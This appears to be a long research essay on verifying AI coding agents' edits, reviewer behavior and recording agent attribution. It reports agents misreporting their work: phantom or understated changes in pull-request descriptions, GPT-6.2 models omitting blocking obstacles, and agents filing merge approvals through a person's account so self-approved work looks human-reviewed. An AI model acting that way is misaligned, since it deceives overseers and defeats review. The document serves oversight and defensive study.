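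With four models and four sets of tasks, the second agent did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. Standard measures of code complexity explained little of the drop. A better predictor was whether the first agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the original raised an error. When the second agent succeeded with only one version, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83. But Patel and colleagues could directly link only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a change. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also no longer current.

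A newer study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), found almost no penalty for starting from an agent's own earlier work instead of the developers' code, as long as the earlier tests passed. Pan, Zhang and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a set of 100 three-task series from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once from each starting point, which gave 1,996 pairs of results.

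| Tests of earlier tasks, in the agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved and all earlier tests passing, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed some earlier test, and later runs almost never fixed the fault. Part of the gap in the first row is automatic, because an unfixed failure also counts against the next task. But the agents also solved the new task, counted on its own, 7.6 points less often. Many of the failures on earlier tests came from tasks the agent had got wrong or left undone, so they don't measure how often it broke working code. The agents also couldn't see the tests, whereas a company can run its old tests after every edit.

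The two studies may differ because CodeThread had agents rewrite whole functions from scratch, which gives them many more chances to change a detail that no test covers. SWE-Maintain contains an example of such a detail, from a task in which an agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3. The developers had defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When the developers' later code, which relied on the shared names, was added to the project, eight of ten tests failed for a reason unrelated to the task at hand.

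Inherited errors also don't appear in later diffs, because those diffs start from a file that already contains the errors. Periodically comparing the current file with the last version a responsible person checked can still reveal them.

### Which check to use

The table lists the easiest check that is usually adequate for each kind of edit. Existing tests should run after every code change, since running them takes almost no effort.

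| Edit | Cheapest adequate check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clause or file copied exactly | Hashes, plus a list of new text | New text elsewhere can override it |
| Block of code moved | Git's zebra mode, plus existing tests | The same code can behave differently in a new place |
| Code reformatted | Syntax-tree comparison | Altered comments |
| Function renamed | The same rename in the old version, then a tree comparison | Names that the program assembles while running |
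| Two branches merged | Remerge-diff, plus existing tests | Edits that don't overlap but contradict each other |
| Self-contained function rewritten | Differential fuzzing | Rare inputs, bad inputs and side effects |
| Short, critical calculation rewritten | Symbolic execution | Both versions may contain the same old error |
| Code that uses files, networks or databases rewritten | New tests that simulate failures, and a person who reads the change | Failures that nobody thought to simulate |
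| Spreadsheet or slides edited | Object-by-object comparison, including formulas and hidden content | The requested edit itself may be wrong |
| Binding clause reworded | Someone who knows the rule reads both versions | The reader may miss a change in meaning |

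## What reviewers notice, and what the agent tells them

Several of these checks end with a person reading the change, which is the step that failed at Sketch. How much a record of edits helps therefore depends on what people notice in it. Because nobody can read everything closely, it also depends on whether they can rely on the agent's summary to decide where to look.

### Size, speed and the order of files

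Reviewers tend to report fewer defects per line when a change is long or when they read it quickly. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers reported the most defects per line in changes under 200 lines. When they read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they usually reported fewer defects per line than average.

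Cohen's company sold the review software that Cisco was using, and nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Long changes may have had fewer defects per line, because they are often blocks of code that somebody moved. But the pattern is plausible, and it makes the 400 lines an hour in the billing example look like an upper limit.

Programmers at Google rarely face this problem, because their changes are small. *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined the logs of nine million reviewed changes. The median change modified 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. The agent in the billing example moved 1,900 lines, about 80 times the median.

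The order of the files also affects what reviewers notice. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and in *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that files near the top of a pull request received more comments than files further down. They then planted two defects in different files and asked 106 people to review the change, swapping the positions of the two files for half of them. One defect was equally easy to find in either position, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last, which would turn a 50% chance into about 26%. A team can easily apply this by listing the files with changes in behavior first and the moved text last.

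Reviewers also spend less of their effort on defects than people expect. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied developers at Microsoft, who named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Of 570 review comments, only about 14% concerned defects, mostly small errors in logic, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code. A `continue` in place of `break` is a small error in logic of the sort reviewers do find when they read the line with some suspicion, but at Sketch the line was in a block that looked as if it had only moved.

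### How reviewers say they treat agents' code

Reviewers report being much warier of AI-written code, especially when an edit is not supposed to change what the code does. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked respondents how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming the automated checks had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

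| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for refactoring, at nearly 33 points. This caution is sensible, because a claim of "no change in behavior" includes behavior that the tests don't cover. The answers on documentation are more worrying, because two-thirds of the respondents would accept an AI's edits without asking for a reason, and automated checks are unlikely to catch a change from "must" to "should".

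The survey probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written code always came second, and it asked about additional *human* explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits. People may also report stricter standards in a survey than they follow when they are busy.

The respondents did describe some changes in those habits. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 125 had begun to check more actively, for example by running the code or reading its tests. One no longer just skimmed routine code and new tests, because AI-written tests can raise measured coverage while missing important cases. A few had stopped writing long, educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output.

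Many respondents also use the description to decide whether to review a pull request at all. About 57% require a clear description or statement of intent before they start, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a pull request with a vague or generic one. About half put off very large changes that aren't split into parts. These are reasonable ways to save time, but they reward an agent for a convincing description, and language models can write convincing descriptions that are inaccurate.

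### The traces that reviews leave behind

Most pull requests by agents show no sign that a person reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such requests in popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI agents. A person took part in the remaining 16%.

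These figures seem to suggest that people wave agents' work through, but a comparison within the same projects doesn't support that.

| Pull requests in the same projects | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people only, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. In the projects outside this comparison, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, which raised the overall figure to 61%. That figure therefore probably reflects the kinds of project that accept many pull requests from agents more than how reviewers regard agents.

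People did comment differently on agents' pull requests. About 26% of their comments there were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Someone giving such instructions may be reading the agent's code carefully, or may only be trying to get the tests to pass.

The data can both undercount and overcount human review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read every line and approved it silently. They also counted a comment containing only "thanks" as human review. Someone investigating a fault a year later also can't tell from a lack of comments whether a reviewer read the change carefully or didn't read it.

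When people do comment on an agent's code, they go back and forth slightly more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) draws on 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of changed code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. When a person began the review, conversations averaged 1.76 comments for human-written code and 11.8% more for agent-written code, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing agents' code, so the comparison is less solid than the size of the dataset suggests.

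Some of the extra discussion was about the agent's abilities rather than the code. In one case, a reviewer sensibly asked an agent to move the changes to one component into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then admitted that it couldn't create pull requests. The conversation went on for 16 turns, and the reviewer complained about the offer.

Requests to explain the purpose or reasoning behind a change also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Perhaps reviewers didn't expect a useful answer from an agent. But "Why did this line change?" is one of the questions most likely to expose an edit that nobody asked for.

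### Can other agents do the reading?

If people can't keep up, a team might have AI agents review the code as well. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or possible improvements, which seems useful for catching silent changes. But developers adopted only 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of the code that people suggested. AI reviewers also made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers had many to reject. A rejected suggestion isn't always a bad one, but a developer who rejects five out of six may stop reading them carefully.

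Pull requests that only AI agents reviewed also fared worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 45% of them were merged, compared with 68% of those that only people reviewed, in a sample of 3,109. This is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews, because people may have ignored the pull requests they didn't want. Better evidence comes from 98 pull requests that closed without merging. In about 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI reviewers' feedback counted as useful.

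The reviewer may also be the agent that wrote the code. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, this was true of 872 of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. An agent that misread a comment when it moved a block could easily misread it again when checking the block. The exact comparisons that catch a changed word avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone interpreting the code.

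It seems to be common for companies to have AI agents review code that the same agents wrote. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. 47% said their organizations relied on agents for this, though 52 of the participants didn't finish the survey. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits if managers believe that human review is a bottleneck, as 45% of the respondents did.

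Some of the answers are less flattering to the industry, and these are more useful here:

- 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.
- 58% said that they understand the intent of that code but not every detail.
- 67% said that pull requests have become larger.
- 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

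The 82% looks hard to reconcile with the 16% of agents' pull requests that showed human participation on GitHub. But the survey covers people at work describing their own organizations, while the GitHub data covers public projects and misses silent reading. Both could be accurate. (Some teams have deliberately stopped reading most of their code, which is a separate matter.)

The second and fourth answers matter most for a record of edits. A reviewer who understands the intent but not the details will approve a refactoring that has the right purpose, even if one word is wrong. A record that separates copied text from new text gives reviewers who don't know where to look a place to start, as long as the labels are accurate.

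### Do descriptions match the changes?

The agent's description is the most convenient guide to a pull request, and on average it appears to match the code well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, January 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Ogenrwot and Businge measured the similarity between embeddings of each description and its diff, using CodeBERT, a model trained on both code and ordinary language. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where identical embeddings would score 1.

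The descriptions and diffs had very few words in common, which isn't surprising, since a description like "Charge late fees as a percentage" needn't share any words with the code that does it. Ogenrwot and Businge reasonably conclude that agents' descriptions are about as consistent with the code as people's. The 0.94 doesn't mean that the descriptions are 94% accurate.

The scores don't seem to go anywhere near zero, since even the worst match among the 24,014 pull requests by agents scored 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge didn't report what a description scores against the diff of an unrelated pull request. If that score is also around 0.9, then 0.94 is little evidence that a description matches its own diff. The sample also leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected, including any they rejected because the description was false.

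Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for the bad cases directly. They combined three signals, each between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal reflects whether the description's length suits the size of the change. The file-type signal reflects whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type signal reflects whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A pull request that scored below 0.61 counted as badly mismatched.

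By this measure, 406 of 23,247 pull requests by agents (1.7%) had a badly mismatched description. The true number is probably higher. When two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand, the formula found only 55% of the bad mismatches, and 74% of those it flagged were real. If the same rates held for the whole set, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be badly wrong:

406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 550

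This estimate is rough because the hand-labeled sample was balanced across agents, tasks and scores, not drawn at random. But a team that receives 50 pull requests a week from agents could expect about one of them to have a bad description.

The formula also shows which errors are likely to go undetected. If a description says the agent added tests when it added none, a file-type signal of 0 and perfect scores on the other signals give 0.6, just low enough to flag. But if the description mentions only a small rename when the agent also restructured thousands of lines, the pull request passes even if the scope signal drops to 0, because perfect scores on the other two give 0.7.

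The description "Move this block to a new file" could have received a perfect score for the change at Sketch. It would have matched the size of the diff, the files and the kind of task, and only the word `continue` in the code would have contradicted it.

### Claims about changes that aren't there

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or badly mismatched. The most common type, at 45%, was what they call a phantom change, a described change that isn't in the code. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholders or boilerplate.

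Many phantom changes were probably unfinished work. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests, and the researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers will notice an empty diff. A phantom change is more dangerous within a real change, for example when an agent says it updated all eight references to a function but updated only seven.

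Understated scope is the more serious problem for anyone checking that the rest of a file stayed the same. It was the most common type of mismatch in refactoring, at about 40% of the total there. Reviewers most need an accurate account of the changes in refactoring, because the diffs are long and mostly uninteresting.

Projects merged only 28% of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Most of that difference comes from Copilot, which had only eight of its 234 merged, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers catch bad descriptions. Among the other four agents, projects merged about 62% of the badly mismatched pull requests and about 82% of the rest, so a bad description evidently didn't usually prevent a merge. Some of the merged pull requests in the mismatched group will have been wrongly flagged, and a useful change can have a poor description.

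### Why a high average can hide the case that matters

An average similarity of 0.94 is compatible with hundreds of false descriptions. Suppose that 98% of descriptions score 0.94 and the other 2% score 0.75. Then

0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.75 ≈ 0.936

which still rounds to 0.94. Among 24,000 pull requests, that 2% would be 480.

That example is also too optimistic, because it assumes that a false description gets a low score. A false description is usually wrong about only one detail, such as "No other changes" above a diff with one other change. The rest still matches the diff, so the similarity score hardly changes. Embeddings overrated damaged documents in DELEGATE-52 for the same reason. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, and it was almost useless. It flagged 60% of pull requests, and on the hand-labeled sample only about 8% of its flags were right.

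A rare error can be more harmful when an agent's descriptions of its edits are usually accurate, because a reviewer who has read 50 accurate descriptions will probably skip any text that the 51st describes as moved.

The description is therefore a better guide to what to read first than to what to skip. If an agent writes that it changed how the program rounds late fees, the reviewer should start there, and loses little if the agent exaggerated. If it writes that it only moved the other 1,900 lines, the reviewer still needs a program to compare them with the originals. A program can check a specific claim such as "Copied clauses 1 to 14 without changes" in a second, but nobody can confirm one as vague as "Improved the structure and clarity of the policy."

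### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

An agent can also describe every edit accurately and still mislead reviewers, if it doesn't mention that something stopped it from doing the job properly. Suppose an agent has to merge a security policy, a staff handbook and an appendix on contractors, but the appendix is missing. It could merge the other two files and report that the new handbook is ready. Every sentence in the handbook would have a source, and a redline would look normal, but the rules for contractors would be missing.

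OpenAI has found this kind of omission in its current models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The reader is left unaware of the obstacle whether or not "deception" is the right word.

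The result is a warning against assuming that each new model will report its work more fully than the last. It also has an encouraging side, since OpenAI said that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This resembles the bug-fixing experiments, where one added clause made models' edits smaller. A person who uses the same model through other software may not get those instructions, and could add something like this:

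> At the end, list every file you could not open, every check you could not run, and every part of the task you left out. If there were none, write "None".

Requiring the agent to write "None" makes an omission easier to identify, because the agent has to make a false statement instead of saying nothing. The list can still be unreliable, so the software that runs the agent can keep its own log of which files the agent opened and which commands failed, and a program can compare the log with the list. A diff can't replace this log, because it shows what the agent changed but not what the agent couldn't read.

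### Warning about new information in prose

Most of this evidence comes from code, where reviewers at least expect to see a diff. Many people who edit prose with a chatbot get back a complete new draft. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested an alternative called InkSync, after first surveying 64 professionals. About 80% had used a chatbot to edit documents, and 17% of respondents said they copied the chatbot's version in full. Most of the others picked out the parts they wanted by hand, which means comparing two drafts by eye.

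In InkSync, the model proposes separate edits instead of a new draft. Each edit contains the original words, the replacement, and a label indicating whether it adds new information. The program discards an edit if the original words aren't in the document. Otherwise it underlines the passage and shows the inserted and deleted words, and the writer accepts or dismisses the edit.

Laban and colleagues added three safeguards to this. The program warns the author when an edit adds new information. The author can then ask the program to suggest web searches that might confirm or refute the edit. Later, a second person can audit the document in a view that marks all text from the model.

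To test the safeguards, the researchers asked 35 people to adapt a travel company's sales email to a particular customer and destination, such as Madagascar. They secretly told the model to introduce subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. Each person edited one email without the warnings and searches and another with them, then audited an email that a participant had edited.

| Average per email | Without warnings and searches | With warnings and searches |
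|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits the model suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits the author accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The safeguards nearly doubled the share of errors that authors kept out, but more than half of the errors still got in. When a second person audited the email, the two together prevented or detected 73% of the errors. The auditors therefore caught roughly half of what the authors let through. This is good evidence for having someone other than the author check a document, and for showing that person which words came from the model.

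Checking one edit took 44 seconds on average. At that rate, checking 50 new facts in a long report would take about 37 minutes, which is reasonable for a contract but too long for a routine email. Participants checked only about two of the six edits the model suggested for each email.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The participants seem to have done the tasks in the same order, so by the second email some may have realized that the model was unreliable. Errors were also far more common than they would be in normal use. People stay alert when they find an error in every other suggestion, but probably not when they find one in 200. InkSync used an early model, and a current one would make fewer factual mistakes, so people reviewing its edits would probably be even less alert.

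InkSync's warnings also wouldn't catch the most harmful changes to a policy. Replacing "must" with "should" adds no new fact, so the model wouldn't label it as new information, and an author who had learned to look for the warnings might accept it without checking it. The audit marks only text from the model that is still in the document, so it can't show that the model deleted the exception for security updates.

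A version for policies would need different warnings, and a program could produce most of them without using the model. It could flag every edit that changes a number, a date, or a word such as "must", "may", "not" or "except", and every edit that deletes a condition. It would raise some false alarms and still miss a change from "employees" to "you". But it would put the weakened rule about lost laptops at the top of the compliance officer's list, even if the agent described the edit as a small improvement in tone.

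## Recording which agent made which edit

Suppose the compliance officer discovers in March that the laptop rule has said "should" since the fall. An old copy of the policy shows what the rule used to say. The officer will also want to know who or what changed it, on whose instruction, and which other documents the same agent edited that day, since those may contain similar mistakes. To answer these questions, the record has to identify who or what made each edit and who requested it, as well as what changed.

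A full record of where an edit came from would include the model, the tool it worked through, the instruction it was given, the session (one continuous run of the agent) and the person who approved the result. Teams can keep this information in several places, each with its own weakness.

| Place | What it usually holds | How the information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer, a labeled line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The tool, and sometimes the model | Someone turns it off or deletes it |
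| Separate account for the agent | Which agent made each commit, comment or approval | The agent works through a person's account instead |
| Git note, a text attached to a commit without altering it | Anything the team chooses | Git does not share notes by default |
| Line-level trace file | The model and session behind each range of lines | A later merge or squash replaces the commit it refers to |
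| Session log | The instructions, the agent's replies and the commands it ran | It stays on one laptop, or the software deletes it |

An entry's value as evidence also depends on who or what wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes entries that the software running the agent produces automatically, entries that someone infers afterward, and entries that the agent reports about itself. A log entry for a paste command is better evidence of an exact copy than the agent's statement that it pasted something. The system descriptions in the survey did not establish that anyone could tell if a record had been altered, so a team that may need the log as evidence should keep it where the agent can't write to it.

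### A record of 40 moved lines

In January 2026 the makers of the coding tool Cursor published a draft format for line-level records, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which any company's tools can read and write. Suppose an agent moves a 40-line block into a file called `fees.py` by retyping it. A record in this format might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f0c7a52-91de-4b68-a2c4-d05e6b1f8a97",
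  "timestamp": "2026-03-10T09:15:00Z",
  "tool": {"name": "cursor", "version": "2.4.0"},
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "a1b2c3d4"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "fees.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the conversation)",
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 112,
        "end_line": 151,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d07c3e4"
      }],
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
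        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The record attributes lines 112 to 151, as they stood in commit `a1b2c3d4`, to a particular Claude model and links to the conversation that produced them. A valid record can omit the model, the tool and the commit, because the format requires only a version number, an ID, a time and a list of files with their line ranges. The format has no standard field for the person who approved the edit or the text it replaced.

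Attribution alone can't reveal a silent change because the record lacks the earlier text. If 39 of the 40 lines are exact copies and the other has `continue` where the original had `break`, the record accurately attributes all 40 to the model, but the reviewer still doesn't know which line to read. A deletion is even harder to see because, as in InkSync's audit view, no text remains to carry the label. The hash doesn't solve this either, because it identifies the new text. A program could compare it with a hash of the old block, but only if someone had made one for exactly those lines.

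A person can look up a line by running `git blame`, which finds the last commit to change it, and then finding the trace for that commit. This fails if the team has squashed its commits, because the new commit has a different ID. Cursor left open how to handle rebases and merges and where to store the records. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, writes the records to a folder on the developer's computer and shares some of the information through Git notes.

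*Tracybot* (2026) describes a more convenient way to read such a history, an extension for the VS Code editor that highlights the lines an agent wrote. Clicking a line shows the messages that led to it, the model that replied, and the other lines changed in the same task. Seeing those other lines is the most useful feature for the compliance officer's question about what else the agent edited. One risk is that the extension marks every line it hasn't traced as human-written, presumably including code from agents it doesn't support.

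### What programmers want to look up

Programmers seem to want these records mainly for checking their own work. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers who used AI assistants. One wanted to see which sections the AI had written and which prompts had produced them. Another found it annoying when new AI-generated code got mixed with their own uncommitted work, because the two were hard to separate. A third had tried to commit after every change the model made, but found that annoying and often forgot.

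They disagreed about whether the history would help when reviewing someone else's code. One thought it would show "which sections to look at more". Another didn't care where code came from, or how its author had prompted the AI, as long as it worked and looked good.

Eight people in their twenties are too few to represent programmers in general, but both reactions make sense. The conversation behind an edit can run to many pages, and a reviewer checking whether a block changed when it was moved would learn more from a diff. An author who remembers asking for something odd an hour ago has more use for the prompt. Exarhakos and colleagues went on to build EvoGraph, which automatically saves the prompts and code changes as a branching history, so people don't have to remember to record them. In a test with 20 people, participants felt it helped them track AI-generated changes better than an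 ordinary chat-based assistant did.

### The Linux kernel tries a label and drops it

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows what happens when a large project does rely on people to remember. In version 7.0, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add a trailer naming any AI agent they had used and its model version:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
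```

When another developer asked in July 2026 why the kernel needed so much detail, Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Developers could find the commits a model had affected if a copyright ruling went against it, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet did not know whether either use would prove valuable.

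Others thought the model names mostly gave software companies free advertising. Theodore Tso, whom Chehab (2026) quotes in a related thread, added that some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public. A patch that Corbet circulated later that month shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", and by September the kernel documentation used the short form. The change removed the advertising, but the trailer no longer served either purpose that Corbet had recalled, since nobody can search for one model's commits if every model has the same label.

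In October kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping even the short form. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 ordinary commits up to the seventh release candidate of Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Jeff Layton had already argued in July, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), that the data were flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for them. Another kernel developer pointed out that maintainers couldn't enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny having used a model and nobody can prove otherwise.

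Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in July that the tag was already useful, because he wanted to know when to review a patch as a model's work. By October he supported removing it. In early November, the kernel documentation no longer included the requirement.

Under the current rules, AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add that line and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must also say explicitly if it could not build or test the fix. That requirement would catch some of the obstacles that OpenAI found its models had left unreported.

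Contributors still have to explain how they used AI, but in sentences instead of a tag. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks which tools they used, which portions of the content those tools affected, and how they tested the result. It also asks for the prompts, or a summary of them after a long session. This is much more helpful to a reviewer than "Assisted-by: LLM", because it can distinguish a model that wrote a new function from one that moved an old one. (Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested a compromise in the discussion of Corbet's patch, a tag that lists what the model did, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".)

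The explanation may be harder to find later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers now want the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Cover letters don't become part of the Git history, so someone who traces a fault to a commit years later would have to search the mailing list. The blogger complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether a model introduced a defect. The loss is real but smaller than it appears, because so many people omitted the tag that an untagged commit had never been good evidence of human work.

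The Kubernetes project similarly separates the two questions. According to LWN's summary of the project's policy, quoted in a message in the July discussion, contributors must disclose AI assistance but may not list an AI as a co-author or in an "assisted-by" trailer.

### Exceptions for light editing

The kernel's guidelines don't apply to spelling and grammar fixes, reformatting, or mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. This is reasonable when a formatter or an editor's rename command makes the change, since nobody needs a written explanation of which program adjusted the spacing. But an agent can also rename a variable by retyping the whole function, and a model that Abdulhai and colleagues asked to correct a student's grammar reversed the conclusion. Even when the task is trivial, an agent that rewrites the text can change more than it was asked to. A better exception would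 cover only edits made by programs that can't reword anything.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. The duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning. It applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date, though an amendment delays it by a few months for systems already on the market.

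Correcting the commas in a policy presumably falls under the exception. Changing "must" to "should" is harder to classify because it looks like standard editing but alters the meaning of a binding rule. A provider can hardly know in advance which kind of edit its system will make when a user asks it to polish a document. The mark wouldn't help the compliance officer much anyway, since it identifies a text as a machine's work without showing which words changed. A company that wants a record of its agents' edits therefore can't rely on Article 50(2) for one.

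### Recognizing unsigned work

When the label is missing, a program might still recognize an agent by its style. Ghaleb (2026) tested this in *AgenTag* on 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents and 6,618 that the dataset labeled as human. Even with the agents' names, trailers and standard templates removed, Ghaleb's system could identify which of the five agents had written a pull request. Its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.96 when common agents counted for more and 0.84 when all agents counted equally. On a balanced set of AI and human pull requests, it distinguished the two with an F1 of 0.89.

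Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. The system therefore identifies agents by how they write about their changes, and would probably perform poorly if a person wrote the description.

Single commits are harder to identify. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects and masked the agents' signatures. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.859, which means it would rate a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit about 86% of the time. But agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that rate the best precision was 0.332. At least two out of three commits that a detector flagged had no known connection to an agent.

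A made-up detector shows how both figures can be true. Suppose it flags 60% of agents' commits and only 8% of people's. Among 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 35 by agents and 75 by people:

35 ÷ (35 + 75) ≈ 0.32

The real precision may be somewhat higher than the study's figure, because the study counted any unsigned agent commits as human. Such commits do exist. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, Cursor lets them turn off its trailer, and VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. In an earlier dataset, 5% of the pull requests labeled as human contained an agent's identifier.

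The detectors also depended on patterns that can change. The typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people, so a user who asked for short messages would remove much of the evidence. One detector trained without Claude Code's commits recognized them barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.524. For Copilot, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits used a standard template.

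A wrong guess can also be unfair to a person. Horikawa and colleagues describe an unsigned pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The available evidence doesn't settle who was right. A team can use a detector to decide which commits to look at first, but shouldn't use it to accuse anyone. The researchers conclude that companies that build agents should record attribution when the commit is made, because no detector can reliably determine it later.

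### When an agent uses a person's account

Recorded attribution can also mislead. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) audited twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a review of how it controls changes and protects data. Its three engineers included Manji, the technical lead, who ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Most of these sessions acted through Manji's own GitHub account.

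From October 3, 2026, GitHub allowed a merge into the main branch only if someone other than the author had approved it and a required test had passed. Manji rechecked all 263 merges up to October 16, leaving out those by a bot that updates dependencies. Every one had a valid approval and a passing test for the exact version merged. But for 71 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, the change also carried an agent's signature, so one agent had helped write it and another had filed the approval. GitHub's record showed these as one person checking another's work.

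In some of those 71 cases, Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on. In others, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which cases he or she had decided, and the session logs could show only that an agent had issued the command. The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but one engineer reported using agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checking their findings before posting.

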